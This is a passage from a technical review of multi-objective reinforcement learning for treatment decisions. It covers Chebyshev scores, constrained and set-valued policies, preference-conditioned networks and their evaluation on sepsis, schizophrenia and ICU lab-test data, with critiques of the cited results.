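where the maximum is over treatments a, T is the total number of steps, and r(s, a) is the reward vector for giving a in state s. The utility function now applies only once, to the complete total. To keep the number of cases finite, Peng and colleagues round R to a grid. They prove that the resulting policy is close to optimal when the utility function is smooth and the number of objectives is small and fixed.

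The extra information makes it harder for a program to learn from records alone. Ten levels for each of two objectives turn 750 patient states into 75,000, even before including the number of steps left, and the same records have to cover all of them. Peng and colleagues' full algorithm fills such gaps by exploring, which a hospital can't allow.

### Chebyshev scores

A *Chebyshev score* measures how far an outcome falls short of an ideal point, usually the best achievable value on each objective. In the four-treatment example, the ideal point is (9, 9). The score is the larger of

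w × (9 − relief) and (1 − w) × (9 − freedom from side effects),

and lower is better. At w = 0.5, Gentle and Strong score 4, Reserve 2.2 and Moderate 2.05. Among these treatments, Moderate is the best choice for any w from about 0.34 to 0.66. The score finds it because it considers only the worst shortfall, which a high score on the other objective cannot offset.

But Chebyshev scores don't rule out the coin flip. Its average outcome of (5, 5) scores 2.0, which narrowly beats Moderate. The coin flip loses only if the system scores each patient's outcome and then averages the scores, which gives 4. As with the product, the result depends on which criterion the designer chooses.

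The score depends only on the worst shortfall, so it can also rate a policy as highly as another that dominates it. The *augmented* version breaks such ties by adding a small term for the total across objectives. Röpke and colleagues use it in a method that searches for the whole Pareto front, including its dents. In each search, the method tries to find a policy that beats a chosen reference point on every objective. If it finds one that cannot be improved on every objective at once, it can rule out everything that policy dominates and everything that would beat it on all objectives. If it finds none, it rules out everything above the reference point. The method repeats these searches until no undiscovered policy can differ from a known one by more than a set tolerance on any objective.

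With two objectives and a tolerance of one tenth of each range, the method needs at most 100 − 81 = 19 searches. With five objectives, the limit is 100,000 − 59,049 = 40,951. The guarantee assumes that every search gives the right answer. Searches that use neural networks often don't, so the method backtracks when a later result contradicts an earlier one. Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, also use weighted Chebyshev scores but aim only for Pareto-stationary policies. No small change to such a policy improves it on every objective, though a very different policy might be better on all of them.

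### Ranked goals with thresholds

Clinicians may find it more natural to say "keep the risk of death below this level, then shorten the stay". *Thresholded lexicographic ordering* works this way. The user ranks the objectives and sets a minimum for each one except the last. The algorithm compares treatments on the first objective, treating all values above the minimum as equal. If treatments tie, it compares them on the next objective, and so on. Strong, Moderate and Reserve tie when the minimum for relief is 4.5, and Moderate wins on side effects.

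Dornheim notes that to use the method in Q-learning, the task must end after a limited number of steps, and objectives with a minimum must produce rewards only at the end. Survival at discharge meets the second condition, but an hourly organ failure score does not.

Even then, the method can go wrong when chance affects the outcome. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) shows this with the example of a spaceship that delivers goods to another planet and returns with the payment. The spaceship has three options for each leg of the trip.

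| Route | Outward: chance of success | Outward: average time | Return: chance of success | Return: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 100% | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 5.5 | 90% | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 85% | 0 |

The user wants the fastest round trip with a success rate above 88 per cent. The best deterministic policy goes out directly and returns indirectly, which succeeds 90 per cent of the time and takes 14.5 time units on average. The learning algorithm never finds this policy because it chooses the return route separately, and the direct return meets the 88 per cent limit and is faster than the indirect one. Combined with a direct return, a direct outward leg would lower the overall success rate to 81 per cent, so the algorithm chooses the indirect route out. The resulting trip also succeeds 90 per cent of the time but takes 19.9 time units, so the best policy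 dominates it.

Including past rewards in the state doesn't help, because a ship that reaches the other planet has always collected zero on the success objective. The same error could occur in a two-stage treatment. The limit on risk applies to the whole course, but the algorithm may take all the allowed risk in the second stage when taking it in the first would have saved more time.

Here too, randomising does better on average. If the ship teleports out and returns indirectly on 65 per cent of trips, and takes the indirect route both ways on the rest, it succeeds 90.25 per cent of the time and takes an average of 13.2 units. But some trips take 22 units, while others take 10 or fail during teleportation. Vamplew and colleagues note that many users would prefer more consistent results.

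### Constraints and the critical-care experiment

A designer can also maximise one objective subject to minimum values for the others. If the minimum applies to averages, this too can favour randomising. With a minimum of 4.5 for relief, giving Gentle to 56.25 per cent of patients and Strong to the rest gives average scores of (4.5, 5.5), which beats Moderate on side effects. To avoid this, a designer must require a deterministic policy or apply the utility function to each patient.

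Constraints also require someone to know suitable minimum values in advance. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) bases them on the clinicians' past results. The user chooses weights, and the algorithm maximises the weighted sum. It considers only policies that, with high probability, do at least as well as the clinicians on every objective, within a small margin of error. It also limits how far the policy may depart from the clinicians' choices, more tightly where the records contain few examples.

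They tested the method on the records of 20,954 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. They grouped the patients' measurements into 750 states and used the same 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses as earlier work. The survival objective gave +100 for survival and −100 for death. The other objective subtracted 10 each time the policy chose a treatment that appeared fewer than ten times in the training data for that state. The table gives off-policy estimates.

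| User's weights | Method | Survival return | Penalty for rare treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Survival only | Weighted sum alone | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Survival only | With constraints | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Both equally | Weighted sum alone | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Both equally | With constraints | 86.8 | 2.5 |
| Rare treatments only | Weighted sum alone | 58.3 | 0.04 |
| Rare treatments only | With constraints | 76.1 | 0.07 |

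Whichever of the two objectives got all the weight, optimizing the weighted sum alone gave worse results than the clinicians' on the other. Adding the constraints prevented this. With equal weights the constraints were unnecessary, but Satija and colleagues say that such weights are generally hard to find.

The constrained method was also less useful to someone who cared only about survival. The policy it found for her had an estimated survival of 66.1, lower than that of the policies it found for the other two users, which also met both constraints. Satija and colleagues do not claim that their solutions are optimal.

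The policies also differed in how aggressive their recommended treatments were. In 722 of the 750 states, clinicians' most common choice was to give no vasopressor. Ordinary reinforcement learning for survival alone recommended a vasopressor in 562 of those states, often at a high dose. The constrained policy with equal weights recommended a vasopressor in 93 of them.

The survival estimates are hard to believe. Ignoring discounting, 64.8 corresponds to a mortality of about 18 per cent and 97.7 to about 1 per cent, and better dosing of two treatments is very unlikely to prevent nearly all deaths from sepsis. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that constraints restrict a policy than that they save lives. Satija and colleagues warn against reading the results as a claim that the policies are ready for intensive care.

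Later research has extended parts of this approach. Röpke and colleagues' method can search for deterministic policies in the concave parts of the Pareto front, and Peng and colleagues' method can optimise average utility, but neither method's guarantees cover learning from a fixed set of hospital records. Lin and colleagues' offline method infers weights from demonstrations and can also infer safety constraints.

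Requiring a policy to match clinicians on every objective also rules out most of the choices that adjustable policies are supposed to offer. If clinicians already achieve Middle's results in the earlier example, the constraint excludes Fast, which has lower survival, and Slow, which has longer stays. A patient who would accept a higher risk of death to go home sooner could not get Fast, whatever weights she entered. To offer it to her, someone would have to set the survival minimum below what clinicians now achieve.

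## How can policies for every preference be computed exactly, and what if preferences change mid-treatment?

When treatment involves only a few decisions, an analyst can compute the best policy for every reward weight at once, so nobody has to choose weights before training. Lizotte and colleagues published a method for two objectives in 2010. *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions* (Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, 2012) extended it to more objectives, with a practical version for three. Both methods are exact in that they cover every possible weight, but the outcomes they compare are still estimated from data.

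### Storing a score for every weight

The exact method works backwards from the last decision. For each state and treatment, it stores a function of the weight w instead of the single number that ordinary Q-learning stores.

At the last decision, the best achievable score is the upper envelope of the treatments' lines, meaning the highest line at each weight w. In the earlier example with Fast, Middle, Slow and Weak, the envelope has corners at w = 0.43 and w = 0.75. The computer only has to store the corners and end points, the scores there, and the best treatment between each pair of neighboring points. Finding the corners takes about as long as sorting the treatments.

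The next step back averages over the states a patient may reach. Suppose the four treatments are the options for patients who have improved. Patients who haven't improved have two options, with short-stay and survival scores of (0.6, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.5). If an earlier treatment leads to each state half the time and brings no reward of its own, its value is the average of the best score in each state.

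| Weight on survival | 0 | 0.43 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score if improved | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Best score if not improved | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Between neighbouring columns, both best scores are straight lines, so their average is too. The average therefore has a corner wherever either score has one, and nowhere else. Barrett and Narayanan's earlier algorithm combined every outcome pair from one state with every pair from the other. For two states with 100 pairs each, that makes 10,000 combinations, whereas the newer method stores only about 200 corners.

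The algorithm then compares the treatments available at the earlier decision. Their values now have corners too, so it cuts the range from 0 to 1 at every corner. Within each interval all the values are straight lines again, and the algorithm finds the envelope there. If the same treatment is best at both ends of an interval, it is best throughout, and the algorithm can move on. It repeats the averaging and the comparison until it reaches the first decision.

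### Regression in place of averages

In a clinical trial, hardly any two patients have exactly the same measurements, so an analyst can't average over everyone in a given state. Lizotte and colleagues use linear regression instead, which predicts the score from a patient's measurements and treatment. The coefficients of a least-squares regression are weighted sums of the patients' outcomes. At the last decision, two regressions therefore cover every weight:

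β(w) = (1 − w)β₀ + wβ₁,

where β₀ holds the coefficients for short stay alone and β₁ those for survival alone. At earlier decisions, the regression predicts each patient's immediate reward plus her best later score, which has corners. The algorithm repeats the regression at every corner that any patient's score has and interpolates in between.

A regression can give some patients' outcomes negative weight, so the estimated values are not always convex in w, although the true values are. Lizotte and colleagues point out that Barrett and Narayanan's algorithm depends on convexity and cannot represent nonconvex estimates.

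### How fast the pieces multiply

Every patient in the data can add corners. With n patients and k treatments, the maximum number of corners grows by a factor of about nk with each additional decision. In the simulated depression trials of Lizotte and colleagues, that factor is 3,870, but the median number of corners grew only fourfold, from 790 at the second decision to 3,160 at the first.

Even if the number of corners grew only fourfold with each decision, the exact method would be impractical for intensive care. Three days in four-hour windows means 18 decisions, and the first would have more than three trillion corners. The method therefore suits trials with two or three stages. The policies may be far simpler than the values, since neighbouring pieces often recommend the same treatment. Lizotte and colleagues suggest that a smooth approximation could work well.

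### A decision aid with three outcomes

Their example uses CATIE, an 18-month US trial of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. Most patients started on one of five drugs, chosen at random: olanzapine, risperidone, quetiapine, ziprasidone or perphenazine. Patients who stopped their first drug could move to a second phase. Those whose symptoms it hadn't controlled had an even chance of receiving either clozapine, a more toxic drug that doctors usually keep as a last resort, or one of three others. Those who had stopped because of side effects received one of four drugs at random. Random assignment removes the confounding that affects hospital records.

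The three outcomes were symptoms, body mass index (BMI) and quality of life, each converted to a percentile. BMI matters because many antipsychotics cause weight gain. With three outcomes, the possible weights form a triangle instead of a line. Each corner puts all the weight on one outcome, and the decision aid divides the triangle into regions according to which drug is best. The number of regions could grow very quickly, but a standard method for dividing a plane into triangles keeps the growth similar to that for two outcomes. Lizotte and colleagues left an efficient version for four or more outcomes to future work.

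For a new patient with mid-range symptoms, the aid recommends ziprasidone if BMI has a large weight and olanzapine otherwise. For a patient who stopped her first drug because of side effects, risperidone is best at intermediate weights. If the first drug didn't work, clozapine is best unless BMI has a large weight. In the side-effects group, once the weight on BMI is fixed, the split of the remaining weight between symptoms and quality of life usually makes no difference. The researchers suspect that the two improve together. If so, a doctor could often choose a drug by asking only how important it is to avoid weight gain.

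The method can also identify drugs that are not best for any patient at any reward weight, which could help a hospital decide which drugs to stock. In the first phase, perphenazine and quetiapine were in this group when symptoms and BMI were the only outcomes. When the researchers added quality of life, each drug was best for at least one patient at some reward weight. A hospital that dropped the drugs based on the first analysis would have relied on an incomplete list of outcomes.

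The boundaries in the triangle look more certain than they are. The analysis gives no margins of error and doesn't correct for missing data, so near a boundary the recommended drug may rank first only by chance.

### When the weights change after the first drug

Lizotte and colleagues treat the patient's preference as a part of her state that "does not evolve with time". The algorithm depends on this assumption because it calculates the value of a first drug at weight w as if the second drug will be the best one for the same w.

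Suppose drug A leads only to the outcome (9, 1), where the scores are for symptom relief and freedom from side effects. Drug B leaves a later choice between (8, 2) and (2, 8). A patient starts with weights of 0.9 on relief and 0.1 on side effects:

A: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2

B, then (8, 2): 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4

B, then (2, 8): 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6.

The algorithm recommends A. After some months of side effects, her weights become 0.1 and 0.9. A is now worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 to her, while B would have let her choose (2, 8), worth 7.4.

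Having a policy for every weight only partly helps when preferences change. If she had taken B, the stored results would include the best second treatment for her new weights, but after A there is no choice left to make. When the algorithm compares A and B at the first decision, it assigns no value to keeping a choice open. It recommends A when the weight on relief is above 0.5, and B followed by (2, 8) when the weight is below 0.5. It never recommends B followed by (8, 2), except in a tie at exactly 0.5.

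If the patient's later weights are the ones that count, B is the better start when the probability that they reverse is more than one in eight. With p as that probability, A is worth 8.2 − 6.4p on average, and B is worth 7.4 whether or not they reverse. An analyst could build this probability into the model by treating the preference as a part of the state that can change. But that would take data on how treatment alters what patients want, and the surveys of seriously ill patients can't reliably separate real changes from inconsistent answers.

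Lizotte and Laber consider fixed preferences unrealistic in clinical work, because living with a treatment can change how much a patient minds its side effects. Their method returns several treatments at each decision and lets the patient and doctor choose again each time, instead of predicting how preferences will change.

### Sets of acceptable treatments

Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson (2012) first introduced a simpler form of the *set-valued policy* in *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes*. Clinicians specify the smallest difference on each outcome that would justify changing a patient's treatment, rather than how one outcome trades off against another. With two treatments, the policy recommends one alone if it is better by at least the specified difference on one outcome and not worse by the specified difference on the other, and otherwise returns both.

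Suppose the margins are two percentage points of survival and one day in hospital. If one treatment raises survival by three points more than the other and adds half a day, the policy recommends only that treatment. If it adds two days instead, the policy returns both treatments because the outcomes conflict. The policy also returns both if the treatment raises survival by one point and adds half a day, because neither difference exceeds its margin. A doctor needs to know why the policy returned both, since the patient's values should decide when outcomes conflict, while cost or convenience can decide when the differences are too small to matter.

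In simulations, Laber and colleagues compared recommending a set of treatments with using fixed weights to choose one. When the treatments' effects conflicted for only 10 per cent of patients, a fixed weighted sum did well unless its weight was far from the patient's own. When the effects conflicted for 45 or 80 per cent of patients, even a slightly wrong weight could do nearly as badly as always picking the worse treatment from the set. A clinician who picked the better treatment from the set 75 per cent of the time had fairly stable results whatever the patient wanted.

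That 75 per cent is an assumption, and the usefulness of the sets also depends on how many treatments they exclude. When 80 per cent of patients had a single best treatment, even the worst choices from the sets beat an unaided clinician who was right 75 per cent of the time. When only 10 per cent of patients had a single best treatment, the sets excluded so few treatments that choosing from them was hardly better than choosing from all the treatments.

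### Permissive and strict sets

When there are several decisions, the outcome of the first treatment depends on the user's later choices, which a set-valued policy leaves open by design. Lizotte and Laber therefore calculate the outcomes of each first treatment under many possible later policies, then offer two rules for deciding which treatments to keep.

The *permissive* rule keeps a treatment if at least one continuation leads to an outcome that no other first treatment can beat. The *strict* rule keeps it only if this holds for every continuation within the later sets. If the example also included a drug C, with a later choice between (7, 1) and (5, 6), the permissive rule would keep C because nothing dominates (5, 6). The strict rule would drop it because a patient who later chose (7, 1) would be worse off on both objectives than with B followed by (8, 2). The strict rule can also reject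 every treatment if each has a continuation that another treatment beats.

Lizotte and Laber describe the strict rule's recommendations as safe even if preferences change. This is true only in the sense that, as long as the user keeps choosing from the sets, no alternative will turn out to have been better on every objective. Both rules still keep drug A, the choice that the patient in the example regrets, because nothing dominates (9, 1). The sets also show her B and the outcomes that remain possible if she takes it, but she or her doctor still has to judge whether that flexibility is worth giving up 0.8 points under her present weights.

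The number of possible later policies is a practical problem because it can double with every patient who has two acceptable treatments. Lizotte and Laber consider only policies that a linear model could produce, which excludes erratic ones that switch back and forth between drugs as a symptom score rises. For the CATIE patients whose first drug hadn't worked, this restriction reduced the number of later policies from 1,048,576 to 98. The computation took less than a minute, but computing time still grows exponentially with the number of patient measurements in the model and, in the worst case, with the number of decisions.

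### Practical domination

Pareto dominance counts every difference between treatments, however small. It excludes a treatment that is only trivially worse than another, though a doctor would probably keep it as an option. It also keeps a treatment that is trivially better on one objective and far worse on the other, which a doctor would probably rule out.

Lizotte and Laber's first remedy is *practical domination*. Treatment A practically dominates treatment B if B is worse by more than a set margin on at least one objective and not better by more than that margin on any. Suppose the margin is 0.5 and the treatments are X (4.9, 4.9), Y (3, 5.2) and Z (1.8, 5.6). X practically dominates Y, which is 1.9 worse on the first objective and only 0.3 better on the second. Y practically dominates Z in the same way. But X doesn't practically dominate Z, because Z is 0.7 better on the second objective.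 If only X and Z are available, the policy returns both. Adding Y removes Z, even though the policy doesn't recommend Y either, and this would be hard to explain to a patient.

*Strong practical domination* avoids this by excluding a treatment only if another is at least as good on every objective and better by more than the margin on at least one. With a margin of 0.5, Reserve from the earlier example stays on the list beside Moderate, which is only 0.3 better on each score. This rule also keeps treatments that are slightly better on one objective and much worse on another, so the researchers attach a warning to them.

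### How many drugs remained in CATIE

Lizotte and Laber applied these rules to 1,460 CATIE patients, with symptoms and BMI as the objectives and a margin of 2.5 percentile points. The table shows how many of the five first-phase drugs remained. The first row counts every drug that is best for some fixed weight.

| Rule | Average number of drugs kept | Patient states with at least one drug excluded |
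|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear preferences | 2.26 | 100% |
| Pareto dominance, permissive | 4.14 | 68% |
| Strong practical domination, permissive, without drugs that carry a warning | 4.30 | 55% |
| Strong practical domination, strict | 2.56 | 100% |

With fixed linear preferences, the only recommendations for a large share of patients were olanzapine, which does well on symptoms, and ziprasidone, which does well on BMI. The Pareto sets also include more moderate drugs. They contain more than four drugs on average, so they must often include perphenazine or quetiapine, which the earlier two-outcome analysis found were never best.

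Requiring safety under every later choice removes most of the gain. This strict rule kept 2.56 drugs, only slightly more than fixed preferences did. The fairest comparison is with the 4.30 in the row above, because the Pareto row defines dominance differently.

Lizotte and Laber argue that if two rules are both acceptable for an application, the one that leaves more choice is preferable. By that standard alone, a program that always returned all five drugs would be best. The Pareto rule returned all five for 32 per cent of patient states, and in those cases a doctor would have learned nothing about which drugs to avoid. The counts show that the method offers more options, but the study did not test whether patients or doctors choose better with them.

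### When a longer list helps

A longer list helps when the user knows something missing from the data, such as an allergy or what the patient can afford. It also helps when the policy shows the expected outcomes beside each treatment, as Lizotte and Laber propose, so the user can see the trade-offs.

The list gives little guidance when the objectives conflict for most patients, and adding objectives makes this worse. If the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses in the sepsis studies had random, unrelated scores, an average of about 4 would be Pareto-optimal with two objectives, 8 with three and 13 with four. Thirteen acceptable doses are too many to be much help to a doctor whose patient is deteriorating.

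Set-valued policies can guarantee more when there is only one reward. Lizotte and Laber build on work by Milani Fard and Pineau, whose sets guarantee nearly the best return even if the user always picks the worst treatment in them. With several objectives, there is no single return to guarantee, so a user can stay within the sets and still get an outcome she dislikes.

### Ordering blood tests in intensive care

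*An Optimal Policy for Patient Laboratory Tests in Intensive Care Units* (Cheng, Prasad and Engelhardt, 2018) adapted the set-valued method to hospital records. Frequent blood tests cost money, cause discomfort and can contribute to anaemia, but testing too rarely may delay treatment. The study used data from 6,060 patients in MIMIC-III and covered four tests: white blood cell count, lactate, and two measures of kidney function, creatinine and blood urea nitrogen. The policy determines every hour whether to order each test.

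The reward has four parts. The first three give credit for a test if the organ failure score has just risen by at least two points, if a treatment such as antibiotics or dialysis begins in the next hour, or if the result is likely to differ from the last one. The fourth is a penalty of e^(−h/6), where h is the number of hours since the last test, so the penalty for repeating a test is 0.85 after one hour and 0.02 after a day.

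Stays of at least 24 hourly decisions are too long for the full method, so Cheng and colleagues excluded dominated actions at each step without tracking every later policy. The resulting sets of actions are of little use here, because ordering a test usually brings more information and not ordering it saves money, so both options tend to remain. They therefore reduced each set to a single recommendation by ordering the test only if doing so was better on all four objectives, after adding an allowance to the cost objective. They tuned this allowance until the policy ordered about as many tests as clinicians had in the training data. The allowance works much like a fixed weight, with its value set by past practice instead of by the user.

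On the test data, the policy ordered 44 per cent fewer white cell counts and 27 per cent fewer lactate tests than clinicians, and each of its tests yielded about twice as much estimated information. The policy was tuned to match the clinicians' total, so the reductions probably come from how the researchers counted tests. When the policy recommended a test several times before the clinician next ordered one, they counted only the first recommendation, because the records can't show what the policy would have advised if someone had followed that recommendation. This rule makes it impossible to tell how many tests the policy would save a hospital.

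Riachi and colleagues found another reason for doubt, as the off-policy estimates often rated random test ordering above the clinicians' own. Even a policy that ordered tests one per cent of the time appeared to gain more information than clinicians, who ordered far more often. The researchers suggest that the study's model of clinicians' behaviour was poor, because nobody ordered a test in most hours and the model may have simply learned to predict no order.

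They also object that the organ failure score could penalise frequent testing of very sick patients, but that doesn't fit the published formula, which rewards a test when the score has just risen. The credit for treatment is more questionable, because a test earns it whenever treatment starts within the hour, even if the doctor had decided on the treatment before ordering the test.

The sepsis method of Shirali and colleagues uses sets only as an intermediate step, then makes the final selection using the survival reward. Doctors don't have to review a long list, but they also lose the choice that set-valued policies were meant to give them.

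## How does a neural network learn one policy that takes the preference as an input?

The exact methods would have to store too many pieces of the value function to be practical in intensive care, but a neural network can approximate them all. This network, called a *preference-conditioned policy*, takes the preference weights as input along with the patient's state, so a clinician can change the weights after training and get new advice from the same model.

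### Why one vector of Q-values is not enough

A simpler idea would be to learn one vector of Q-values for each state and treatment, with an entry for short stay and an entry for survival, and to apply the weights afterwards. This works for evaluating a fixed policy, but it fails for finding the best one. Write **w** for the pair of weights (1 − w, w), and let a dot mean "multiply each entry by its weight and add". The Bellman update would then have to be

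**w** · Q(s, a) ← **w** · r + γ max **w** · Q(s′, a′)

for every **w** at once. As Shirali and colleagues point out, the left side is linear in the weights and the right side is not, because the maximum can select a different treatment at each weight.

Suppose a treatment brings no immediate reward and leads to a state where the patient can continue with Fast, Middle or Slow from the earlier example. Ignoring discounting, the best achievable score is 0.8 at w = 0, 0.55 at w = 0.5 and 0.7 at w = 1. The score from a single vector is a straight line in w, so matching the best scores at w = 0 and w = 1 would require the vector (0.8, 0.7). This combines the short stays of Fast with the survival of Slow, which no policy achieves, and it gives a score of 0.75 at w = 0.5 instead of 0.55.

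### Training on sampled weights

Abels and colleagues solved this by making the weights an input, so the network estimates a vector Q(s, a, **w**). Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, set out the update. Training draws a recorded step (s, a, r, s′) and a set of weights, then computes the target

y = r + γ Q(s′, a\*, **w**),

where a\* is the treatment with the highest weighted sum in the next state. It then adjusts the network to reduce the squared distance between Q(s, a, **w**) and y. The weights decide which treatment comes next, but the target remains a vector. *Near-Minimax Multi-Objective RL under Predictable Adversarial Preferences and Preference-Free Exploration* gives a statistical reason for keeping the goals apart in this way, since combining past outcomes under weights that someone chooses later can make learning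 unreliable.

The same record can be used to train the network for every set of weights, because the reward vector doesn't depend on them. Training also doesn't require knowing what the doctor in the record was trying to achieve. In the example, with γ = 0.99, a weight of w = 0.1 selects Fast and gives the target (0.79, 0.20), while w = 0.9 selects Slow and gives (0.20, 0.69). For continuous doses, a second network takes the state and the weights, outputs a dose, and is trained to raise the weighted sum that the first network estimates.

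Training covers only a sample of the possible weights, and the network interpolates between them. In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) object that earlier methods assume, without checking, that similar weights have similar best policies. With weighted sums, this is false at every switch point, such as the one between Middle and Slow, where the best policy changes abruptly. A network that varies smoothly with the weights will make this change gradual, so near the switch point it may output an intermediate dose that neither policy would give.

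Kubo and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a smooth version of the Chebyshev score:

u = −τ log Σ exp[ wₖ(Iₖ − fₖ)/τ ],

where fₖ is the policy's average result on objective k, wₖ is that objective's weight, Iₖ is an ideal result and τ controls the smoothing. As τ approaches zero, u approaches minus the largest weighted shortfall. They prove that, with finitely many states and treatments, each set of positive weights has exactly one best outcome vector, which changes continuously with the weights as long as none of them comes too close to zero. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks. The score also applies to average outcomes, so a coin flip between Gentle and Strong can again pass for a balanced treatment.

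### The conservative penalty

*Conservative Q-learning* counteracts the overestimation of treatments that doctors rarely gave by adding a penalty to the training error:

α { log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) }.

The sum runs over all treatments a′, a is the treatment in the record, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is close to the highest Q-value in that state, so the penalty is large when another treatment has a much higher Q-value than the recorded one. If the recorded treatment has a Q-value of 5 and a single untried alternative has a Q-value of 8, the difference in the brackets is 3.05. If training lowers the alternative's Q-value to 4, the difference falls to 0.31. Shirali and colleagues apply the penalty to each objective separately and average the results.

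This penalty can work against the purpose of an adjustable policy. Doctors rarely gave the treatments that make sense only under unusual weights, so the penalty lowers the estimated values of those treatments most. A clinician could enter an unusual weight and get a recommendation close to ordinary care, with no sign that the penalty had overridden that weight.

### Asking for an outcome

Zhu, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making via Offline Multi-Objective RL*, use no Q-values at all. Their Pareto-Efficient Decision Agents (PEDA) learn from records which action occurred in a given state when the rest of the run went on to earn a given return. At test time, the user requests a return and the model outputs the action that tended to precede it. The *return-to-go* at step t is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end,

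gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T,

with one entry for each objective. One version of PEDA uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which processes the last several steps. A simpler version uses only the current step. When Zhu and colleagues gave the transformer the weights as a separate input, it tended to ignore them, so they attached the weights to every state, action and return.

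For the woman with sepsis, a clinician might put a weight of 0.7 on survival and 0.3 on a short stay, and request survival with discharge after 12 days. PEDA rescales each return so that the lowest value in the data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If stays in the data range from 0 to 30 days, the request becomes 1 for survival and 0.6 for stay. Multiplying by the weights gives 0.7 and 0.18. The transformer receives these two numbers, the two weights, the 48 numbers that describe her condition, and the same information about earlier windows. It outputs doses of fluid and vasopressor. Four hours later, the system updates the numbers that describe her condition, changes the request to survival with discharge after 11 days and 20 hours, and predicts again.

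Zhu and colleagues found that requesting the maximum return on every objective fails. No run in the data achieves it, and when objectives conflict no policy can, so the model has to extrapolate from a request unlike any in its training data. In the example with three policies, that request would be (0.8, 0.7). PEDA therefore also learns which returns go with which weights. At w = 0.5, it should request something close to Middle's (0.5, 0.6).

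Even requesting an outcome that some patients in the data achieved can be dangerous if they achieved it by luck. Suppose that under treatment A one patient in ten goes home after 5 days and the other nine die, while under treatment B everyone goes home after 14 days. Every patient who survived with a 5-day stay then received A, so the model recommends A when asked for that outcome. It has learned which treatment preceded the outcome without accounting for how often the treatment leads to it. This hardly matters for a simulated robot that responds predictably to its controls, but it matters in sepsis because chance has a large effect on who survives.

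### Hypervolume and the D4MORL benchmark

To compare methods that produce many policies, researchers mostly use *hypervolume*, the amount of outcome space that the policies dominate. With two objectives it is an area. Draw a rectangle from a reference point, such as (0, 0), to each policy's outcome, and measure the area that the rectangles cover together. For Fast (0.8, 0.2), Middle (0.5, 0.6) and Slow (0.2, 0.7), it is

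0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.38.

A higher hypervolume is better, but the measure can miss problems that matter to patients. Removing Slow lowers it only from 0.38 to 0.36, although Slow is the best policy for everyone whose weight on survival is above 0.75. Hypervolume also ignores which weights lead to which policy. A model would still score 0.38 if it gave Slow to people who cared most about short stays and Fast to those who cared most about survival. Its *expected utility*, the average weighted score over a range of weights, would be lower than that of a model that matched them correctly.

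Zhu and colleagues tested PEDA on D4MORL, a benchmark they built from 1.8 million runs of six simulated robot tasks. Five tasks have two objectives, such as speed and energy saving, and one has three. The table gives the 2023 results for four robots on the expert data with the widest range of weights. Hypervolume is in millions, except for Hopper, which is in tens of millions.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
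|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies that produced the data | 6.32 | 5.79 | 2.09 | 5.21 |
| PEDA, simpler network | 6.41 | 5.78 | 2.02 | 5.14 |
| PEDA, transformer | 6.21 | 5.73 | 2.00 | 4.89 |
| Conservative Q-learning with weights as input | 5.76 | 5.63 | 0.33 | 3.21 |
| Plain imitation with weights as input | 4.88 | 5.54 | 1.23 | 3.74 |

PEDA nearly matched the policies that had produced the data and slightly surpassed them on Ant. Conservative Q-learning did badly on Hopper, partly because of how Zhu and colleagues implemented it, since Lin and colleagues later reached 1.71 with their own version.

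The benchmark makes imitation unusually easy because each run comes from a policy trained for a specific set of weights and is labelled with those weights. About 70 policies supplied the runs for Ant, and 2,445 supplied those for the three-objective Hopper. A hospital equivalent would be dozens of groups of doctors, each perfectly following a different published trade-off between survival and bed days.

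### When the records reflect other people's priorities

Doctors share training and guidelines, and hardly any would treat a patient as if only a short hospital stay mattered. Their records therefore probably cover a narrow range of unlabeled weights, which causes problems both inside and outside that range.

A decision that suits one doctor's priorities can be a bad example for treating another doctor's patient. Many offline methods keep a policy safe by pulling it towards the recorded actions, but this pulls it in the wrong direction if some of those actions served different priorities. Lin and colleagues call such records *preference-inconsistent demonstrations*. On simulated robots, they used all the data to train a separate policy for each of the two objectives. Both policies did worse than those that had produced the data, and their results were nearly the same, although they were supposed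 to pursue opposite goals. Performance improved as the researchers removed runs made under different weights.

When the weights behind a run are unknown, Lin and colleagues estimate them by dividing the run's return on each objective by its total return. A run with returns of 6 and 2 gets weights of 0.75 and 0.25. For each set of weights, they then train on runs with similar estimates, using models flexible enough to represent several styles of behaviour. On the "amateur" part of D4MORL, where random changes disturb many actions, their best version had a higher hypervolume than PEDA on Ant (6.15 against 5.81) and Hopper (1.88 against 1.68). On the expert data, the two methods were about equal.

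The estimate makes sense if a run's result mostly reflects what the policy was optimizing for, but a patient's result also reflects how ill she was. With the earlier stay score of 1 − days/30, a patient who dies on day 2 has returns of 0 for survival and 0.93 for stay, so the method would infer that her doctor gave survival no weight, even if the doctor tried hard to save her.

For each new set of weights, Lin and colleagues also adjust how strongly the policy imitates the records, which takes 30 trial runs. That is easy with a robot, but in intensive care it would mean treating 30 patients before the setting was ready.

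### Extending a policy to weights outside the data

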